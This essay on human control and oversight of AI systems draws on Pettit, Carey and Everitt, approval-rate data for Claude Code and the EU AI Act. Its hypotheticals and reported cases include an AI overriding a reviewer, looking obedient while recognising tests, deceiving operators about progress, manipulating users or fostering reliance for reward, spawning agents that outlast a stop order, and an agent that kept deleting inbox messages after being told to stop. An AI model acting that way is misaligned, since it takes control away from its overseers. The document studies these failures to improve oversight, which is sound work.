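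Pettit (2024) says in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that one agent controls another's choice to the extent that it can hinder one of the options at will. His example is a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. A visitor can go anywhere, but only because the doorkeeper allows it.

For Pettit, someone who would block an option if the other person chose it already has active control over that option. Standby control requires only the power to block the option if the controller wants to. Black never intervenes, but he has active control because he would prevent Jones from choosing anything else. An operator who is determined to stop an AI agent from deleting a database also has active control over that option. The same operator has standby control over routine commands, which they are happy to allow but could stop if they changed their mind.

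Pettit mostly discusses this kind of power as a threat to the person subject to it, but people can also use it to keep a powerful institution in check. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) says that citizens can control how a government behaves "on an active or standby basis", so they do not have to decide every policy themselves. But their control must not depend on the government's good intentions. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but that depends on the master's will "remaining a goodwill". In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) therefore requires that the people's influence on government be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". He expects it to be unconditioned if citizens are ready to resist.

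Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, makes the same point with an imaginary committee that governs by standards everyone accepts. The committee still dominates people if nothing forces it to keep to those standards. An AI that stops when asked, only because it currently prefers to, would be like this committee. The operator has more secure control if they can also cut the power or withdraw the AI's passwords and the AI cannot stop them.

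Pettit counts even a small household robot that tidies the furniture as an agent, because it acts on a picture of its surroundings to reach a goal. But to dominate people, an agent must also understand what a choice is, identify the options they face and be able to decide whether to interfere. A simple filter can't do this, so it is like a locked door, and the people who could unlock it are the doorkeepers. An AI agent that can recognise what its operator is trying to do, and can choose whether to allow or prevent it, comes much closer to being a doorkeeper.

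Nobody's control is completely independent of others. An engineer could disconnect the operator's stop button, and a manager could dismiss the operator. Pettit allows for this by treating domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult or risky interference is. An operator therefore has more control over an AI that would have to defeat several separate safeguards to keep running than over one that need only ignore a message.

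### Whose choice does the backup enforce?

Someone else can have the power to stop you without controlling you. In another of Pettit's examples, you want to cure yourself of impulsive weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only with a week's notice. When you beg for it on a Friday, the friend refuses. The friend interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because the refusal follows terms you set.

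An AI backup can be like the friend or like Black. Suppose the company in the filter example lets its human reviewer decide each request and keeps the AI on standby. One version of the AI makes sure the reviewer's verdict takes effect, for instance by resending it if the server drops it. Another does nothing when it agrees with the reviewer and replaces the verdict with its own when it disagrees. If the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent, the 100 harmful requests turn out as follows.

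| Verdicts | Requests | If the AI enforces the reviewer's verdict | If the AI enforces its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 72 | blocked | blocked |
| Only the AI refuses | 18 | goes ahead | blocked |
| Only the reviewer refuses | 8 | blocked | goes ahead |
| Both approve | 2 | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| Total blocked | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The two versions produce the same outcomes for the 74 requests on which the AI and the reviewer agree, and opposite outcomes for the other 26. If the AI and the reviewer shared blind spots, they would agree on 88 requests, and only the other 12 could show which version the company had installed. If they always agreed, no number of past decisions could show this.

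The version that enforces its own verdict blocks ten more harmful requests, so the company might reasonably prefer it. But the company would then be relying on the AI's judgment, and the reviewer could only give an opinion. If the AI's judgment got worse after an update, the reviewer could do nothing about it.

A more worrying possibility is that the AI enforces the reviewer's verdict on every kind of request except one. It would then look obedient in ordinary disagreements. The company could learn more by creating disagreements on purpose, especially over the actions that matter most. For instance, it could tell the reviewer to refuse some requests that the AI is sure to approve, then check whether the AI enforces the refusals. These tests would not be conclusive if the AI could recognise them and behave differently.

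### What a person can guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns Pettit's idea into a measure of how much power people keep when they take advice from an AI. The AI in this model can only talk, so it seems safe, since the person is free to ignore it. But at each step the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have chosen without it. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the AI says:

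W = max over the person's policies of (min over the AI's messages of V).

Here V is the value of everything that happens, with later events counting for less. The person's policy covers what they do when they are not following the advice, and it cannot depend on what the AI says. W has a separate value for each goal the person might have.

Suppose a driver can take the correct turn to their destination, worth 1, or a wrong turn, worth 0. If the driver follows the navigation system 30% of the time, they can guarantee only 0.7, because the system could send them the wrong way every time they follow it. The guarantee stays at 0.7 even if the system has never given bad advice. Oberman deliberately uses the worst case to measure the person's power against anything the AI might want, as Pettit's theory requires.

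Reliance on the AI can also grow with use. In Oberman's model, the next value of ε is

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If a driver starts with no reliance, η is 0.1 and δ is 0, then ε reaches about 0.65 after ten rounds, and the guarantee for a single turn falls from 1 to about 0.35. If δ is also 0.1, reliance levels off at one half. The driver may want to go to the same places as before and feel no loss, but will be less able to get there if the advice goes wrong.

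Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as ε grows, provided the AI can recommend anything the person could have done alone. He also studies an AI that earns a reward when the user approves of its answers. In one example, the AI's best strategy involves building up reliance if a session lasts sixteen rounds but not if it lasts fifteen, so a short safety test could miss the problem. A fixed cap on ε would limit how much of the guarantee people can lose, and wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance.

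The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It is therefore a better fit for a driver who obeys without thinking than for one who checks each suggestion. It also measures what someone could achieve with the best policy, whatever they actually do. By this measure, a reviewer who approves everything unread has as much power as a careful one with the same veto.

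### When a shutdown button is enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the human's behaviour in their conditions for control. In their model, the AI acts, the human may ask it to shut down, and the AI then obeys or doesn't. Let H be 0 if the human asks for shutdown and S be 0 if the AI and any other agents it has created actually shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, where 0 is neutral. They define three conditions:

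- The AI is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that it would certainly shut down if the human asked.
- The human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect a better outcome from stopping the AI than from letting it continue.
- The AI is cautious if the expected value of U would be at least 0 if it were shut down.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets its two conditions and also ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the expected value of U is then at least 0. Whenever stopping would be better, the human asks the AI to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is not harmful on average.

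Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's database to a new server. Half the time the move goes well and the company gains 10, and half the time it goes badly and the company loses 30. Stopping costs nothing. If the operator can see which is happening and the agent obeys, the company gains 5 on average. If the agent ignores the operator, or deceives the operator about how the move is going, the company loses 10 on average. Now suppose the agent deletes the old copy first, so that stopping halfway costs 20. A vigilant operator will still stop the bad moves, since losing 20 is better than losing 30, but the company now loses 5 on average. The agent's lack of caution is at fault because it made stopping too costly, even though the agent obeyed every order and the operator made no mistakes.

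The "do" in the definition of obedience means that we suppose the human asks for shutdown, whether or not they ever would. This distinguishes real control from a good record. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, which requires only that there is no chance of the human asking and the AI carrying on anyway. An AI that would ignore every request meets this condition if the human never makes one. Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever it should. This chatbot, which they call "shutdown aligned", does what is good for its user, but the user has no control over it.

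Their conditions are less demanding than Pettit's, because they describe how the AI would behave under its present policy. An AI that obeys by choice counts as obedient, even though the human then depends on its policy not changing. Their model can also represent a human who pulls the plug, so that the request shuts the AI down directly, whatever the AI decides. The conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. A vigilant human could still prefer to let an AI run if it were curing cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

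### A human in the counterfactual loop

Vigilance takes constant attention, which may be impossible if an AI makes thousands of decisions an hour. One proposed solution is to put the human in the "counterfactual loop". When decisions call for human judgment, the system randomly selects a very small share of them, perhaps 1 in 100,000, to send to a human, who can take as long as they need. For the rest, it predicts what the human would have said if consulted and treats that prediction as the human's answer. The consultations give the system data to learn from and keep the human in practice.

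If the predictions are good, the system fails only when the human would have failed too, which may still be often. In the filter example, a system that predicted the reviewer perfectly would let through the same 20 harmful requests that the reviewer would. But the human could consider each sampled case for a week, so the system might learn to imitate more careful judgment than anyone could exercise in real time.

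This arrangement resembles the one in which the AI enforces the reviewer's verdict, except that for almost every request the AI has only a prediction of that verdict. The human's judgment can guide the system's decisions, but the human can't refuse a request they never see. They may also have to wait for a change of mind to take effect. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and consults a human on one in 100,000, or about ten a day. If one request in a thousand concerns medical advice, the human will see such a request about once every 100 days. A reviewer who becomes stricter about medical advice would therefore need another way to tell the system.

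The proposal also depends on the AI using its predictions honestly. The AI could avoid human influence by ignoring them or by consulting the human only on easy cases. The coin therefore needs to be outside the AI's control, and someone needs to compare the AI's predictions with the human's answers.

### What makes an unused veto real

An operator who has never pressed the stop button still has a real veto over an action if they would know about the action, have time to respond, be able to stop it, and find that the AI complied. Suppose an AI agent begins to delete a customer database, and the deletion becomes permanent after five seconds. The operator's veto could fail in several ways:

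- The screen says only "running maintenance", so the operator doesn't know that there is anything to stop.
- The operator needs ten seconds to read the command and react.
- The operator's account doesn't have permission to halt the agent, or halting it midway would do more damage than letting it finish.
- The agent stops, but a second agent that it started carries on with the deletion.

All of these can be true for years without anyone noticing, if the agent never does anything that the operator wants to stop.

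Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state a similar requirement more generally in their detailed philosophical account of "meaningful human control", which was already a popular but loosely defined demand in the debate on autonomous weapons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain the account's two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

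An operator who has a working stop button and would use it when necessary helps a system meet the tracking condition. But a system can also meet it without anyone on standby to stop it, because the relevant people include its designers and those who make the rules it follows. This matters when an action happens too fast for anyone to veto, as with automatic emergency braking.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show how the tracing condition can fail in cars that switch between automatic and manual driving. The manufacturer may know the limits of the system and its users but pass responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but badly overestimates what the car can do, or their own ability to take back control. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the responsibility, although the driver can take the wheel at any time.

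Before an emergency, a company can partly test whether an operator's veto would work. It can have an AI agent begin a harmless copy of a dangerous action without warning the operator, then record whether the operator notices, how long they take to respond and whether everything the agent started stops. A test at an agreed time would show only whether the stop button works.

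## Approvals that are always given

Suppose a company lets its AI agent act only with a human reviewer's approval, and the reviewer approves every request without reading it. Each action still depends on the reviewer, because a refusal would have stopped it. Under the but-for test, the reviewer therefore gets full credit for everything the agent does, just as a reviewer who read every request carefully would.

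The test gives this result because it changes one decision at a time. An outcome has act-level dependence on a reviewer if a different decision in that one case would have changed it. To find policy-level dependence, we replace the reviewer's whole way of deciding with another, run the same actions through it and see which outcomes change. Every action depends on the careless reviewer's click. But a script that always clicks "approve" would produce the same outcomes, so no outcome has policy-level dependence on having this reviewer instead of the script.

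Any claim about policy-level dependence must specify the replacement policy. If a script that always clicks "refuse" took over, every outcome would change. A careful reviewer who refuses 80 out of 100 harmful actions would change 80 of those outcomes. A company that wants to know whether its review process achieves anything should compare it with automatic approval. Comparing it with a careful reviewer is more useful for deciding whether somebody neglected their job. Someone who approves everything unread may contribute nothing and still be to blame for each harmful action, since they could have stopped it.

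### Responsiveness

A reviewer can also change many outcomes without exercising any judgment, for instance by refusing every tenth action. Responsiveness measures how far a reviewer's decisions vary with whether the action is harmful:

responsiveness = P(reject | harmful) − P(reject | harmless).

Subtracting the share of harmless actions a reviewer rejects from the share of harmful actions they reject gives a score of 1 if they reject every harmful action and no harmless ones, and 0 if their rejections are unrelated to harm. The score is negative if they reject harmless actions more often than harmful ones. Medical statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

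Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, to each of three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Responsiveness | Actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 40% of harmful and 5% of harmless | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.35 | 915 |
| Rejects 1% of both | 1 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 0 | 990 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0 | 1,000 |

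Each of the three reviewers is pivotal on all 1,000 actions. If the company reports how many actions "a human approved", the reviewer who reads nothing will have the highest count.

This reviewer, whose responsiveness is 0.35, catches 40 harmful actions. Someone who rejected the same number of actions, 85, at random would catch 8.5 harmful ones on average, so the reviewer's judgment accounts for the other 31.5. In general, if a share h of N actions is harmful, a reviewer stops N × h × (1 − h) × responsiveness more harmful actions than someone who rejects the same number at random.

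Different rejection rates can produce the same score. Someone who rejects 90% of harmful actions and 55% of harmless ones also scores 0.35, but stops 495 of the 900 harmless actions, so a company should publish both rates. Responsiveness also ignores how bad each harmful action is, and it doesn't measure the reviewer's power to stop actions. A journalist who criticises an AI agent's actions afterwards could be perfectly responsive without controlling any of them.

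Fischer's test for guidance control also depends on whether a person's judgment responds to reasons, but it is much less strict. A reviewer could pass it while rejecting only one in a hundred harmful actions.

### When nobody needs the approval

In the cases so far, the action could not go ahead without the reviewer, but many systems ask for approval without needing it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that for reversible actions, an agent could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels. A user who clicks "approve" during the countdown only makes the action happen a few seconds sooner than if they had done nothing. They could still have stopped it by cancelling, so whether the approval mattered depends on whether we compare it with cancelling or with doing nothing.

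When users approve every action, the log looks the same whether they read each action and agreed or were asleep. The way to tell is to test whether they would cancel harmful actions more often than harmless ones, because an absent user cancels both equally rarely.

Approval is also unnecessary if an automatic approver would have passed the same action. Of the 910 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, the classifier would have passed 110 too, so using it instead of the testers would not have changed those outcomes. Overall, the classifier would have stopped 794 more dangerous commands than the testers did. All 910 approvals have full act-level dependence, and the testers' policy did far more harm than good compared with using the classifier.

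Sometimes an approval that looks necessary is only a request to the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued when told to stop. An approval is necessary only if something other than the agent's cooperation stops the agent from acting without it. One example is a separate program that holds each command until the user answers.

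Users often remove the need for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another common language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Thousands of later actions depend on each of these settings, but the user chooses it before knowing what those actions will be.

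### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people click without reading, because perfect reviewers would have the same rates if only 3% or 7% of the commands deserved refusal. If 3% of commands are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those commands and a user who rejects 3% of commands at random both approve 97%, but the first has a responsiveness of 1 and the second has a responsiveness of 0.

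A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do not approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject one only because they prefer a different design. Careful review of a plan also protects users only if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

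The strongest evidence comes from dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among its testers' ordinary prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so about as often as real users refuse prompts, 3% of the time, their responsiveness fell from about 0.14 to about 0.02. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it suggests that prompts after the fiftieth were close to useless as a safeguard. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

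Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on real commands. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17% of 52 commands that went beyond what the user wanted, giving it a responsiveness of about 0.83. An employee had refused each of those 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A careless approval can therefore do damage beyond the action it was for if an automatic checker later treats it as consent to something else.

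Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Real sessions avoid the artificial setting of the test, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product, and all of these figures come from its articles promoting auto mode. In the same articles, Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

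### Three ways of asking permission

In August 2026, Yan's experiment tested 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a lounge pass, to read the user's private messages and to post publicly that the user was travelling.

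Each participant used one of three systems. In the first, the assistant asked permission for every action. In the second, an AI model had judged the actions beforehand, allowing 8 and referring 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

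| System | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| AI model decides what to ask | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this system, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

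Cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompts, leaving only the more permissive people to answer them. This could explain much of the result for private information, where 10 of the 35 chose "never". It cannot explain the result for spending, where 31 chose "ask" and 19 of them bought the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 who had to approve every action. Even if the other four had all refused it, 54% of the 35 would have bought the pass, against 32% of the 34. Yan's data do not show why, but perhaps people who had just written a rule felt that they had already been careful.

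The participants who approved every action one by one refused 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, so their responsiveness was about 0.54. This is far higher than anything the Claude Code figures suggest. But these participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long series of safe ones.

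An action can also be overreach without doing harm. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 participants who were asked to approve every action agreed, and many of them probably welcomed the help. Without that item, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. But some approvals seem to have been lapses. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they would want in similar situations. Those who wrote their own rules got 56 prompts about things they themselves had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

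Participants reported equally high feelings of control under all three systems, so a survey of users would not have revealed the difference. The study was short and had no real consequences. After random assignment had ended, Yan also recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules, but the result was similar without them.

### Do people check less when something else is checking?

The reviewer in the filter example may be less careful because they know that a filter examines the same requests. When people do less about a problem because others could deal with it, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies.

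AI agents behave in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

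With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team.

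To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, teams did each of these less often. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned part of the work, even when they saw a harm that they would have dealt with alone.

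Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They tried each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, worked much better. It worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, although the document seems to have made the agents more cautious rather than making them check more.

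Naumov and Tao had also recommended giving one party authority over the outcome, but for a different reason. In their theory, responsibility is diffuse when several parties could each have prevented an outcome. Responsibility is by this definition diffuse for every harmful request that both the filter and the reviewer approve, however careful their checks were. Srinivasan and colleagues measure whether agents that would prevent a harm when acting alone fail to prevent it in a team.

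The study included no people, so it does not show that human reviewers become less careful when an AI is there to catch their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect that they would. They review research on complacency, in which people who supervise automation stop watching closely. They also review research on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moments when it fails. They conclude that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. However, this is a position paper, and most of the research it reviews concerns people who supervise a machine's work, not people who share a checking job with one.

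In Yan's experiment, participants who had an AI model screening their assistant's actions approved 46% of the overreaching ones, compared with 40% for those who decided everything alone. The gap is in the expected direction but could easily be chance, since the margins of error for such comparisons were about 11 points either way. The model also screened the actions before the participants saw them and could not correct their mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's testers did badly on permission prompts that had no classifier behind them, so boredom or haste can ruin a review even when there is no second check.

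Whether a backup makes a system safer depends on how well it works and how much people relax because of it. In the filter example, the two checks together stop 98 of the 100 harmful requests if they judge independently. If the reviewer relaxed because of the filter and stopped only 40% of harmful requests instead of 80%, the system would stop 94, which is still better than either check alone. But if the filter stopped only 50, the system would stop 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70, making it less safe than it was without a filter, when the reviewer stopped 80.

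A company could find out by turning the filter off during randomly chosen shifts, telling the reviewers truthfully whether it is on, and comparing how many planted harmful requests they stop in each case. The planted requests would never be carried out, so the test need not put anyone at risk if another safeguard covers the real requests.

### Planting errors

A company usually cannot calculate responsiveness from its records, because it doesn't know which of the approved actions were harmful. It can instead seed errors, which means planting actions it knows are harmful among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Airports test their security staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving a dangerous command did not run it. The company also needs actions it knows are harmless,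 since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Such a test needs many planted errors. If a reviewer with a true responsiveness of 0.35 sees 50 harmful and 500 harmless test actions, the result will fall between 0.21 and 0.49 in about 19 tests out of 20. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester, which gives a good average for the group but little information about individuals. The 13.6% block rate could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one tester in seven always notices and the rest never do. The company should improve the prompts or shorten the sessions in the first case, and find the people who always notice and let them do the reviewing in the second.

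The timing of the planted errors also affects the result. A company that planted them only in the first few minutes of a session would have measured a rate of 17% for Anthropic's testers, more than three times their later rate. Planting more errors gives a more precise result but also changes how reviewers behave. A reviewer who expects to find an error in every ten actions will look harder than one who finds one a month, and may stop looking hard when the test is over.

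The choice of errors can bias the result. The planted commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous, so testers might do even worse with subtle ones. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of. If the company writes its test actions from the same list of known dangers that it used to build the filter and train its reviewers, it will not discover the dangers that both of them miss.

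Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors instead of real dangers. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, dealt with a similar problem when it attacked Anthropic's classifier, by giving Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and keeping another set secret for the retest. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company can likewise train its reviewers on some planted errors and keep others back to test them.

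### The right to a human decision

European law has had to decide when a human's part in a decision is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the result.

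Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an employee were enough to make a decision human, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities therefore requires more than a token gesture from the employee, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority provides act-level dependence, meaning that a different choice by the employee would have produced a different decision. Competence makes responsiveness possible but does not guarantee it, since an expert with full authority may still approve everything.

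The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would claim that it had made no decision.

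The lender's staff could presumably have granted the loan despite the score, so act-level dependence would have put them in control. The Court looked instead at how lenders generally use the score, which is a question about policy. Whether the staff are responsive is a slightly different question. Suppose one employee reads each file with care and nearly always agrees with the score because it is nearly always right, while another looks only at the score. Both refuse almost everyone with a low score, so their refusal rates don't show which one reads the files.

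An experiment could. The lender could give its employees copies of real files with the scores changed, and compare how often they refuse the same applicant with a low score and with a high one:

dependence on the score = P(refuse | low score) − P(refuse | high score).

An employee who looks only at the score would get a result of 1, and one who relies on the rest of the file would get close to 0. This measures the score's influence on the decision more directly than the rate of agreement does. It would not show whether the decisions are good, since an employee could ignore the score and refuse people at random.

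### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system, and also to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2028 for AI covered through the EU's product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to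 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Companies that follow such standards can presume they comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Most of Article 14 concerns whether overseers can reject an output and have the information that would help them recognise a bad one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes these as abilities that overseers should have, but Article 14 requires the supplier to deliver a system that makes them possible. A supplier could therefore meet these requirements and sell the system to a company whose overseers approve everything. Article 26 requires the company to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum for how many errors they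 must catch.

The general requirement that oversight be effective is more useful to regulators. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. People who reject 5% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones probably can't do much to reduce those risks, whatever controls they have. Regulators could ask for the results of a seeded-error test as evidence, and the unfinished standards could specify how to run one.

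The rule that two people must separately verify a remote biometric match is stricter, because either person can prevent the action by withholding confirmation. If both confirmed every match without looking, each would still be pivotal, but neither would have verified anything. Requiring them to verify separately prevents one from copying the other's answer, but each may still check less carefully because they know the other will check too. A test of this rule should therefore plant false matches and count how many both people confirm.

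## How people judge contributors who were not needed

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much credit people deserve for an outcome that would have happened without them. Psychologists have studied what ordinary people think, mostly by asking them about team games. A team that needs one correct answer and gets two resembles the company whose filter and reviewer both reject the same request.

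### The triangle game

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, asked 69 people to count the triangles in complicated diagrams, each of which they saw for 12 seconds. Each person played ten rounds in a team with three computer players. After every round, they saw all four answers and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10. Each person played under one of three rules:

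- The team won if the four players' errors added up to 6 or less.
- The team won if every player was within 2 of the right number.
- The team won if at least one player was exactly right.

Suppose that under the second rule John is off by 4, Toby by 3, Mark by 2 and Kathy by 1. The team loses, and it would still have lost if either John or Toby alone had done better. A plain but-for model therefore assigns all four players 0 blame. The 1/(k + 1) formula, where k is the number of other players who would have to change before a player became pivotal, gives John and Toby 5 out of 10 each and the others 0. A third model bases blame only on the size of each player's error, whatever the team's rule, so John gets 4 and Kathy gets 1.

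Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared each model's predictions with each person's 40 ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for model and 0.42 for the matching model. The formula was the best fit for 52 people, the matching model for the other 17, and the but-for model for nobody, so people did hold players responsible when the result would have been the same without them. They also gave more blame to a player who was off by 4 than to one who was off by 3, although either error was enough to lose the round.

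### Substitutes and complements

The formula could have matched people's judgments even if they were simply splitting a fixed amount of blame. When two players each do enough to lose the round, both methods assign each player 1/2. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) separated the two explanations by giving team members different roles. In its first experiment, 83 students read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two chefs each made a starter, one made the main course and one made the dessert. The team won if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good.

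The two starter chefs are substitutes, because the team needs only one of them to succeed. A starter chef and the main-course chef are complements, because the team needs both a starter and a main course. When all four chefs failed, the students rated a starter chef's blame at 5.55 on a seven-point scale. The rating fell to 4.46 when the other starter was good, although splitting the blame among fewer people would have raised it. When the main course was good instead, the rating hardly changed, at 5.43.

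The second experiment used a team with the same structure, but the players had to click on a moving dot. Sixty-one students said how much they blamed player A, who had the role of a starter chef and failed every time.

| Who else failed | Changes needed to make A pivotal | 1/(k + 1) | Average blame out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except A's substitute | 3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| Everyone | 2 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
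| A's substitute and one complement | 1 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| Only A's substitute | 0 | 1 | 6.95 |

The formula puts the four situations in the right order, although the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 could be chance. But it greatly exaggerates how much being pivotal matters. When everyone failed, A could not have saved the team alone but still got 83% as much blame as when A could have. The formula predicts 33%. These percentages are rough, because people may not use the slider to mark exact proportions.

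The formula also gives all four players 1/3 when everyone fails, whereas the students blamed the two indispensable players more than the two substitutes. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people notice how many ways there are for a player to become pivotal. The dessert chef would become pivotal if the main course and either starter had been good, which makes two routes of two changes each. A starter chef has only one such route. In their revised formula, responsibility is still 1/(N + 1), but for a player who is not already pivotal

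N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + ...),

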